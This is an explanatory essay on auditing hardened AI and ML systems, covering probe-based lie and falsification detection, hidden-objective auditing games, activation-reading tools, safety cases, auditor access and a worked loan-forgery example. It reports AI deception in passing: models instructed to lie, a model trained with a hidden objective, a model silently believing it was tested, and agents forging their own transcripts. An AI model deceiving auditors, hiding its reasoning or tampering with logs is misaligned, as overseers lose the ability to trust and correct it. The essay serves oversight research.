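Goyal and colleagues measured this by training small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors. They varied how much of a model the probe could access, how many queries it received and how many parameters it had, as a measure of the auditor's computing power. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's answer. Higher levels added the numerical score behind the answer and then the activations of the hidden layers (the network's intermediate stages), starting with the layer nearest the output.

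One task was to estimate the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups:

$$\Delta=\big|\,\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid A=1]-\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid A=0]\,\big|$$

Here f(x) is 1 if the model approves applicant x and 0 if it refuses, and A is the applicant's group. A model that approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other has a gap of 0.15.

The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers with a wide range of gaps. Increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for probes with at least 10,000 parameters. Using larger probes reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. Access to more of the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

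Access matters little here because the gap is a difference between average answers, and a black-box auditor already sees the answers. Sample size limits the auditor. If half of n queries concern each group, and the model approves about half of each, a simple comparison of the averages has a standard error of about 1/√n, or 0.5 with four queries, 0.1 with 100 and 0.01 with 10,000.

The benefit of computing power may partly reflect the experiment's design, since comparing two averages takes almost no computation. Each probe received 100 queries as a list of 5,450 numbers, most of them distances between pairs of queries, and the smallest probes had only one neuron in each layer to process them.

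For this kind of audit, a regulator should therefore worry more about limits on queries than about access to the weights. But a small gap does not show that a model is fair. Casper and colleagues warn that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still rely on biased reasoning.

### Detecting a falsified answer

In another task, the auditor submits an input x and the developer cheats by returning the model's response to a different input. A lender might do this to hide how its model treats applicants from a certain neighbourhood. Goyal and colleagues made the substitution hard to notice by choosing an input close to x for which the model gave the opposite answer with similar confidence.

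The probes were scored by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen falsified response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

Probes given only the yes-or-no answer scored about 0.5, regardless of their size or number of queries. On average across all levels of data and computing power, access to the numerical score added 0.08 and the last hidden layer added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first layer added another 0.05, probably because it is closest to the input and keeps details that later layers discard. With all of this access, the average was only about 0.69, although that figure includes probes trained on a single query per model.

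The access needed also depended on how carefully the developer cheated. When the researchers did not match the model's confidence, the substitutes tended to lie close to the boundary between approval and refusal. An auditor could then detect almost all of them from the numerical score alone.

An auditor with a copy of the weights could run the input x through the model and compare the results. Casper and colleagues describe a more restricted arrangement, "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy its weights. This protects the developer's property and is sufficient for many tests. It is weaker against a developer who falsifies answers, because the analysis runs on the developer's computers and the auditor has to trust that they are running the right model.

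### Detecting lies

For the last task, Goyal and colleagues used four open-weight language models, from Mistral, Google (Gemma), Meta (Llama) and Alibaba (Qwen), with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Users asked the models whether simple statements were true, such as that Bishkek is the name of a city. Each model had instructions to answer truthfully in some conversations and to deceive in others. A reply counted as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave the wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judged correctly. The probe had access to the question and the reply but not the instructions.

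The table gives the average AUROC across the four models for the largest probes. Each row includes the access in the rows above it.

| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Summary of the word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Six hidden layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Most of the gain came from a single hidden layer, the one nearest the output. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. With 3,000 transcripts, logistic regression, one of the simplest statistical methods, did about as well as the best neural network in almost every case. If the developer supplies the activations, an auditor could therefore do this analysis on an ordinary computer.

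### An exchange rate between access and data

An auditor can swap one combination of resources for another that gives the same score. The exchange rate is the amount of one resource that makes up for the loss of another. These results, again for the largest probes, show how many transcripts make up for a missing hidden layer.

| Model | Word probabilities, 3,000 transcripts | One hidden layer, 100 transcripts | One hidden layer, 180 transcripts |
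|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.884 |
| Gemma | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.952 |
| Llama | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.952 |
| Qwen | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.987 |

On Mistral, 3,000 transcripts with word probabilities were about as useful to an auditor as 180 transcripts with one hidden layer. A developer who wanted to keep the hidden layer secret could make up for it by giving the auditor about 17 times as many transcripts. On Gemma, it would take about 30 times as many. On Llama and Qwen, 3,000 transcripts without the hidden layer were less useful than 100 with it, so no increase within the range tested would have made up for the missing layer.

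A regulator who set an access rule using Mistral would therefore ask for too little access to Qwen. How far extra data can make up for less access also depends on how reliable the audit has to be. Without access to a hidden layer, no model's average score rose above 0.932 with any amount of data in the experiment, so adding data could not replace that access for an auditor who needed 0.98.

These transcripts also came with labels. An auditor of a commercial model would first have to collect replies and then determine which were lies, and the second step may be harder.

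### Lies of an unfamiliar kind

The exchange rates apply only to the kind of lie the probes were trained to detect. With full access and 3,000 transcripts, the probes averaged 0.99 on that kind and 0.67 on others. In some of these other lies, the model denied knowing the answer to a dangerous question after the user had stated a harmful purpose. In others, it chose a wrong answer to such a question or misdescribed its own character.

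On the deliberately wrong answers, probes with full access did no better than guessing for Llama (0.49) and Mistral (0.47). Detection of these lies was slightly worse with hidden layers than with word probabilities alone. Training on more examples of the familiar lie also tended to make the hidden-layer probes worse at detecting unfamiliar ones. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes overfitted to the lies they were trained on.

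This especially concerns hardened systems. A model trained to resist misuse might feign ignorance when a user states a harmful purpose. That could protect the public, but an auditor assessing what the model can do needs to distinguish feigned ignorance from real ignorance. A detector trained on ordinary lies could miss the difference even with complete access to the model's activations.

### The team without the weights

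For an auditing game in 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and had four teams examine it. Three teams found the objective. The team that failed could only query the model through an API, a remote connection that did not reveal the model's weights or training data. Goyal and colleagues contrast this team with one that had access to both and succeeded.

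The result fits the argument of Casper and colleagues, but a single failure could also be due to bad luck or less skill. It is also unclear whether access to the weights or to the training data made the difference, which matters because a developer might provide one and refuse the other.

Results from a newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, suggest that activations can sometimes make up for missing training data. The tool translates activations into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on a benchmark that required them to investigate a deliberately misaligned model, as reported in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Agents equipped with the autoencoders beat the alternatives and could succeed without seeing the model's training data.

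### What the tools can read

A natural language autoencoder consists of two copies of the model under study. One copy turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original. An auditor therefore needs the model's weights and enough computing power to train both copies, unless the developer supplies a trained autoencoder.

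Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the method at Anthropic to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so in its answer. A black-box auditor could easily have taken the model's good behaviour in those cases at face value.

But the training does not reward descriptions for being true, so a description can read well and be wrong. The researchers therefore checked their findings with independent methods. Prasanna and colleagues found, on *AuditBench* models, that the descriptions can also become less informative after training against disclosure.

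In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-standing aim of fully explaining how neural networks work. That aim has proved difficult to achieve, and tools that translate activations into text have proved more practical. Anthropic now uses these tools in its monitoring, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

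Some researchers are more hopeful about a full explanation. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, argues that researchers misread much of the evidence for superposition, the overlap of features inside a network. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes Goodfire's preliminary estimate that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Mowshowitz considers this an important result but doubts that it means researchers will soon solve interpretability. An auditor who knew every neuron's job would still have to work out how billions of connections combine to produce a decision.

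White-box tools are imperfect, but that is not a good reason to rely on black-box tests, which may be getting weaker. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. An auditor who reads only such a model's text would miss more of what led to its answers. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops, and that the limits of many newer ones are poorly understood.

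### Comparing hardened and unhardened versions

Neither Goyal and colleagues nor Marks and colleagues hardened their models and repeated the audit. *AuditBench* comes closer, but its adversarial training taught models to hide a fault rather than resist misuse.

A first experiment could repeat the falsified-answer task with adversarially trained classifiers. The original probes took about 1,300 GPU hours, which many university groups could afford. The result is hard to predict. Adversarial training makes a model respond less to small changes in its input, so the activations might contain fewer clues about which input the developer used. But it might also push the boundary between approval and refusal away from most inputs. A cheating developer would then have to choose a less similar substitute input, which would be easier to detect.

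For a language model, researchers could take hardened and unhardened versions that show the same fault equally often, and count how many transcripts an auditor needed at each level of access to reach an AUROC of, say, 0.9. The effect of hardening at access level ℓ would be

$$r(\ell)=\frac{n_{\text{hardened}}(\ell)}{n_{\text{unhardened}}(\ell)}$$

where n is the number of transcripts. Suppose an auditor who sees only text needs 500 transcripts for the unhardened version and 2,000 for the hardened one, while an auditor who sees one hidden layer needs 100 for each. Then r is 4 for text and 1 with the hidden layer. Hardening would have hidden the fault only from auditors who could not see inside, and a regulator could solve the problem by requiring access to that layer without asking the developer to weaken the defence. If r were 4 at both levels, the auditor of the hardened version would need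 more data whichever access they had. A value below 1 would mean that hardening had made the fault easier to find.

Because the lie detectors did so poorly on unfamiliar lies, the researchers should also train a detector on the unhardened version and test it on the hardened one. A developer might want to reuse a detector this way after each round of safety training.

Outside assessors may soon have the access to try this. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, to examine its models from inside the company. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the assessors can receive saved versions of a model from different stages of training, as well as source code and training data, depending on what each assessment needs. Apollo plans to have six people at OpenAI for four months. However, Mowshowitz and three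 former OpenAI safety researchers consider the agreements a retreat from chief executive Sam Altman's promise to give assessors the same access as employees. None of the assessments' agreed scopes includes a comparison of hardened and unhardened versions.

The same experiment could include a version with a classifier safeguard around the model. If the classifier blocked 20% of the auditor's queries, the auditor would need to send 25% more queries to collect the same number of answers. But most of the blocked queries would concern dangerous subjects, and extra answers about harmless subjects would not replace the missing ones. To study the model's behaviour on dangerous subjects, the auditor would need the developer to switch the classifier off.

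## Which practices keep a hardened system auditable?

A hardened system stays auditable if outsiders can find out which defences it contains, switch them off, design their own attacks and read the confidential records. Developers have tried all of these, mostly voluntarily and on parts of a system. None weakens the defences on the public system, but they take money and staff time, and some create new ways for secrets to leak. Developers can sometimes avoid the problem by choosing a design that needs less hardening.

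### Keeping track of many parts

An auditor of a system with several safeguards needs a list of them. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access for outside testers. Even the lowest level includes this list and the filters' architecture and performance figures, but it includes only an outline of the training data. The difference comes from the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which expects testers to assess whether safeguards work. On this reading, a developer who adds safeguards also has more to disclose.

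The list should include each defence's purpose. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (February 2025) asks developers to state what their safeguards must prevent and which attackers they have in mind. The developer then writes a plan that describes the safeguards. Some control what a user can get out of the system, some keep dangerous users away from it, and some keep the other protections working over time. If an expert defeats a filter built to stop amateurs, the auditor can use the stated purpose to decide whether this counts as a failure.

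Companies sell the same model with different safeguards, so one list may not cover every customer. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* therefore recommends reporting on each major configuration separately. The report is on the website of the research organisation GovAI and gives its authors' own views.

The list also goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a relaxed filter threshold or a new routing rule can change a system's risks even if the model's weights stay the same. They propose that an audit finding lapse when a version or setting it depends on changes materially. Information security and aviation already have similar rules, but AI systems change much more often. If a system has three components and the developer updates each about once every 60 days, at unrelated times, the chance that nothing changes in the 30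 days after an audit is about 22%. The field has not agreed on a threshold for which changes are material.

Re-testing everything after every update would be wasteful. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining a company's management about once or twice a year, reviewing major releases as they happen, and monitoring settings automatically and continuously. A developer can also rerun a stored set of past attacks after each update, as OpenAI does with GPT-6 Astra. This takes little work, but it only shows whether old weaknesses have returned.

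An auditor needs logs to check individual decisions. A useful log records which version of each component handled a request, what score it gave and whether it acted. The auditor can then tell whether the model refused the request or a filter blocked it. The logs take up storage, and the developer has to protect them because they contain users' data. The model should also have no access to the logging software, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had learned to forge parts of their own transcripts.

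Logs record which component acted, but only an ablation test shows what would have happened without it. Charnock and colleagues include the ability to switch classifiers on and off in their lowest level of access, and Anthropic and OpenAI gave government testers this ability in 2025. The main drawback is the security risk, since the developer has to run and guard a version of the model that will answer dangerous requests.

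### Tests that outsiders design

A developer may measure robustness with an attack that its defence happens to block. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods and criteria instead of confirming the company's. They also suggest that auditors record their questions and criteria before seeing results, which makes it harder to redefine success afterwards. The company should promise not to train on the test material without permission. Auditors can check this by planting distinctive text in the tests and looking for it in later models.

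That promise conflicts with the need to repair weaknesses quickly. As a compromise, the developer can repair the flaws that testers report but keep a separate set of tests unseen. If the repaired system resists the reported attacks but fails the unseen tests, the developer has fixed only the reported examples and not the underlying weakness.

Good adaptive tests need skilled people and time. The Code of Practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues found that outside testers had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With three weeks or less, testers usually have to rely on existing methods rather than design new ones. Tests that use existing methods are the most likely to mislead, because of gradient masking. Automation may reduce the labour. In February 2026 AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated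 technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

Under AISI's principles, developers should also gather several kinds of evidence, have outsiders produce or review some of it, and plan regular reassessments. They should then write a justification that the safeguards meet the stated requirements, show it to outside reviewers, and publish a version with sensitive details removed.

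### A safety case, claim by claim

AISI researchers helped write an example of such a justification, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025). It imagines a developer whose chatbot could help a novice, meaning someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, cause large-scale harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes safety cases that rely on a model's inability to cause harm from those that rely on protective measures. The imagined chatbot is capable enough to be dangerous, so its safety case relies on safeguards.

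The main claim is that the chatbot does not raise the risk of harm above a chosen threshold. Three claims support it:

- **The chatbot adds serious risk in only one way**, by helping novices along a particular path to harm. The evidence is experts' reading of tests of the model's abilities.
- **With the safeguards working, the risk along that path stays below the threshold.** The developer has to show that the tests do not flatter the safeguards, that the calculation of risk is cautious, and that it can correct a problem within a month.
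- **The safeguards stay in place for as long as the chatbot is in use.** The evidence is the developer's written policies and a judgement that no outsider is likely to be able and willing to remove the safeguards.

The second claim needs the most support. The test requests must resemble what a real attacker would ask, and the tested safeguards must be no stronger than the ones in use. The red-teamers must be at least as skilled, well equipped and motivated as novices. The model must also behave the same way in the tests as it does with the public.

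The red-teamers try to get the harmful requests answered, and the developer plots how many they get answered against the time they spend. Account bans would interrupt this work, so instead of banning red-teamers, the system notifies them when it would have done so and adds a time penalty. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account, which determines the penalty. AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards with bans switched off but without such a correction.

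The developer then converts time into risk:

$$R=a\,D\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

Here a is the number of attempts a year, D is the average damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how long people are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance that an attempt of length t succeeds. The developer calculates R with the protected chatbot and again with no chatbot. The difference is the risk that the chatbot adds. (The published formula for the case with no chatbot uses the success curve for an unprotected one, apparently a misprint.)

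Safeguards reduce the risk by making attempts take longer:

$$p_{\text{protected}}\big(r/Q+E(r)\big)=p_{\text{unprotected}}\big(r/Q\big)$$

An attacker who makes Q requests a day needs r/Q days to make r requests, plus E(r) days to get them past the safeguards. Suppose an attack needs 100 requests and the attacker makes five a day. Without safeguards, the attack takes 20 days. If the red team needed 60 days to get 100 requests past the safeguards, the attack takes 80 days with them in place.

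Suppose also that ten people try each year, and that each has a 10% chance of success if they get all 100 answers and no chance otherwise. If 60% would persist for the 20 days this takes without safeguards, but only 5% for the 80 days it takes with them, the safeguards reduce expected successes from 0.6 a year to 0.05. If novices would succeed 0.02 times a year with no chatbot, the protected chatbot adds 0.03 expected successes a year.

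A universal jailbreak would reduce the 60 days to almost nothing. Clymer and colleagues simulated this sudden failure with example figures, and the risk took three months to cross the threshold, so a developer who reacts within one month would be in time. The argument fails for attacks that take only days, a problem the researchers leave open.

The case helps auditors by breaking a vague assurance into claims they can challenge separately. But much of the evidence is expert judgement, including the estimates of how many people will try and how long they will persist. Clymer and colleagues call the calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They also argued in 2025 that language models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to survive safety testing. Anthropic has since found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. This does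 not prove that the model was faking good behaviour, but a developer making the same claim today would need new evidence.

### Letting auditors in without letting secrets out

Auditors who test these claims need information that a company has good reason to protect. Charnock and colleagues' second level, grey-box access, includes the classifiers' responses and the ability to fine-tune the model, and they consider it within reach for leading companies. The third level, white-box access, covers the model and the classifiers themselves, including the thresholds at which the classifiers act. When they wrote, in January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed commercial model.

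The risks differ with the type of access. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, drew on 39 experts to match types of access with dangers such as theft, tampering and accidental exposure. RUSI, a British defence and security institute, produced the study with Google's support. Permission to change a model's internals received the highest overall risk rating, but even ordinary queries could help someone copy a model or find a jailbreak. The ratings are the group's judgements and do not measure how often such things happen.

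The recommended controls are mostly familiar from computer security. Developers should give each evaluator only the access the task requires, set that access to expire automatically, and prevent anyone from exporting the weights. Evaluators should train their staff, report breaches, and destroy data after use. Most of these measures are a small burden compared with the loss they could prevent. In 2023, for example, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers without restricting access to the underlying files, and the full model appeared on a public file-sharing network.

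A secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer whose contents are hidden even from the machine's owner, offers stronger protection. The developer puts in the model, the auditor puts in the tests, and only the agreed results come out, so the auditor never gets the weights and the developer cannot study the tests. An enclave can also produce a signed record of the software it ran, which would help an auditor who suspects the developer of substituting another model.

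Anthropic and AISI have tried this method with OpenMined, which makes software for private data analysis. According to Brundage and colleagues, the trials involved only small systems that were not in commercial use. Charnock and colleagues add that all parties must be online at the same time, and that such tools probably need to become more efficient before they can handle large models reliably.

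Companies can also let auditors examine confidential information on site. Brundage and colleagues compare this to mergers, in which a small separate team reads a rival's confidential files in a controlled room. OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 place evaluators inside the company for longer. Apollo Research plans to use six people for four months, or two person-years of work, plus help from OpenAI staff. Embedded evaluators can follow a system as it changes and ask for records that an outsider would not know existed. But if they work on the company's computers, the company may see how they design their tests. An enclave would protect the tests better, so the two methods suit different parts of an audit.

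No technical method helps if the developer refuses access. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors, like financial auditors, draw unfavourable conclusions when a developer refuses without adequate justification. They also recommend a fair process for resolving disputes. A developer would then have to weigh the downsides of disclosure against a worse audit opinion.

### Avoiding the need for a defence

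When a model is hard to explain, the developer may be able to use a simpler one. A lender that judges applicants by income and repayment history could use a single decision tree. But a decision tree cannot hold a conversation or reliably read a scanned payslip. Forged documents can also fool a model that is easy to explain, and an applicant who learns the tree's thresholds knows which figure to forge.

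Another option is to make attacks harder without changing the model. Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies have no immediate need for robust models, which cost more to train and make more ordinary mistakes. They compare the expected cost of errors for an ordinary and a robust model. Leaving out training costs, a rearrangement of their comparison gives the largest loss of accuracy, z, at which the robust model is still worth using:

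$$z=\frac{c_a\,p\,A}{c_n(1-p)+c_a\,p}$$

A is the ordinary model's accuracy, p is the share of inputs that are attacks, and c_a and c_n are the harm from an error caused by an attack and from a normal error. The comparison assumes that every attack fools the ordinary model. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate, 1% of inputs are attacks and all errors are equally harmful, the robust model can lose only 0.95 percentage points of accuracy before it does worse overall than the ordinary model.

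Raff and colleagues suggest several ways to lower p. A company can require users to identify themselves, replace the model regularly so that old attacks stop working, or remove the vulnerable step from the process. Criminals obtained $77 million from a Chinese government tax office by defeating its facial recognition with stolen photographs and deepfakes. The office could instead have registered people in person and issued digital keys for signing invoices. An auditor can check a digital signature exactly, but a facial recognition network may be hard to explain even if it is robust.

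Another recommended practice is to check a random sample of decisions carefully. If reviewers examine 300 random inputs and find no attacks, the share of attacks is probably below 1%. This works only if the reviewers can recognise an attack.

These alternatives are not always enough. Raff and colleagues name governments, banks and suppliers of models to other companies among those who need robust models. The money from a fraudulent loan may have left the country before anyone notices, so an attack can cost far more than an honest mistake. If it costs ten times as much, the acceptable loss of accuracy in the example above rises from 0.95 to 8.7 points. Makers of antivirus software can't keep attackers away from the model, because anyone can buy the product and study it at home.

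### Four levels of assurance

An audit opinion is easier to interpret if it comes with a standard label for how deeply the auditor looked. Brundage and colleagues propose four such labels, called AI Assurance Levels (AALs), for companies that build the most advanced models. Their cost estimates are rough.

| Level | Duration | Access relevant to defences | Estimated cost | What the auditor could still miss |
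|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Switch classifiers on and off | $300,000–600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice |
| AAL-2 | Months | Remove and examine every safeguard | $1 million or more | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years | White-box access and continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Deception that also compromises the monitoring |
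| AAL-4 | Continuous | Inspect hardware and make unannounced visits | Several million dollars a year | Evasion methods unknown to experts |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Auditors had run early pilots of AAL-1 by January 2026, but AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible. At AAL-1, after three weeks, an auditor might report finding no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor could report that it had reproduced the company's own tests. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI systems and could gain from more demand for audits, though they state openly in a table what each level would miss.

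### One lender's audit file

Suppose a lender reads applicants' incomes from scanned payslips and has three defences against forgery. It has adversarially trained the network that reads the payslips. A separate detector blocks documents that look altered. Three credit models then vote on each application, so that fooling one of them is not enough. The audit file might contain the following:

| Document | Contents |
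|---|---|
| Register of defences | The purpose of each defence, the attacks it should stop and its known gaps |
| Version history | Every change, such as lowering the detector's threshold from 0.50 to 0.40 on 3 March, with the reason and new test results |
| Decision log | The version, score and action of every component for each application |
| Ablation results | Tests of every combination of defences |
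| Outside test report | The methods, the criteria set in advance and the altered payslips themselves |
| Safety case | The argument that losses from forgery will stay below a stated limit |
| Access record | Who has read the file and when their access ended |

The log for one refused application shows that the network read a monthly income of €3,900. The detector scored the payslip at 0.41 and let it through because the threshold was still 0.50. The credit models then voted two to one to refuse. From this record, the auditor knows that the detector did not cause the refusal and that the applicant needs an explanation of the vote. The detector would have blocked the same payslip after 3 March, so a later applicant with an identical document would need a different explanation.

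The lender can turn each of its three defences on or off, which gives eight configurations. Turning a defence off means using an ordinary reading network, no detector or only one credit model. The lender tests each configuration on the same 1,000 forged applications.

| Robust reader | Detector | Vote | Forgeries approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Off | 620 |
| On | Off | Off | 180 |
| Off | On | Off | 170 |
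| Off | Off | On | 540 |
| On | On | Off | 150 |
| On | Off | On | 150 |
| Off | On | On | 140 |
| On | On | On | 120 |

Each defence looks nearly useless when removed alone, because at most 30 more forgeries get through, but removing both the robust reader and the detector lets through 420 more. With the vote off, about 49 forgeries would get past these two if they failed independently, but 150 do. They tend to fail together because the lender trained both on the same collection of altered payslips, as the register of defences shows. The lender would gain more from training one of them on different forgeries than from adding a fourth defence.

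An outside tester who knows how all three defences work then builds 1,000 new forgeries, and the full system approves 310 of them. The safety case should use this figure instead of the lender's 120. Suppose the lender expects 40 forged applications a year, loses €12,000 on each one it approves and has set an annual loss limit of €200,000. The expected loss is 40 × 0.31 × €12,000 = €148,800, which is within the limit. With 60 forgeries a year, it would be €223,200, which exceeds the limit.

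The argument therefore depends on the number of forgers, which the lender can check by confirming a random sample of payslips with employers. If it receives 8,000 applications a year, 40 forgeries are 0.5% of them. Finding no forgeries in a sample of 300 would still be consistent with up to about 80 a year, so the lender would need to check about 600 without finding a forgery to support its figure of 40.

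The lender could shorten the file by obtaining digitally signed income records from employers or the tax authority. It would then need the reader and the detector only for applicants without such records, such as people whose employers issue nothing but paper payslips.

### Objections to the practices

An audit at the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate would cost this lender more than it expects to lose to fraud in a year. Those prices are for companies with the most advanced models, and the lender's three defences would take much less work to audit. If the lender bought the system from a supplier, one audit of the product could serve all the supplier's customers, though each would still have to check its own settings. For a small firm with a simple product, the register, the version history and a sample of checked decisions may be enough.

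A complete file can still be wrong or uninformative. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing could become box-ticking. An auditor can guard against this by rerunning randomly chosen past decisions with the recorded versions. If the results differ, the log or the version history is unreliable, or the system contains randomness that the lender did not record. Even a perfect file would not explain why the network misread a particular payslip.

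Auditors who depend on a company for fees or access may also go easy on it. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit and require a waiting period before people move between the auditor and the company. In other industries, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its income. A firm that audits only advanced AI developers would struggle to stay below that threshold, since even six equal clients would each provide about 17%. At AAL-3 and above, Brundage and colleagues want someone other than the audited company to pay, and they called for progress by the end of 2026 on other ways of paying auditors.

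The lender's audit file is worth stealing because it shows which defences overlap and contains 310 working forgeries. Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of accidental exposure as high for evaluation data, although they consider access to such data among the less dangerous kinds overall. The lender can keep the forgeries and thresholds in a separate section that auditors read only on its premises, and give the regulator the rest. It should also fix the weaknesses before circulating the results, so that the forgeries are of little use to a thief.
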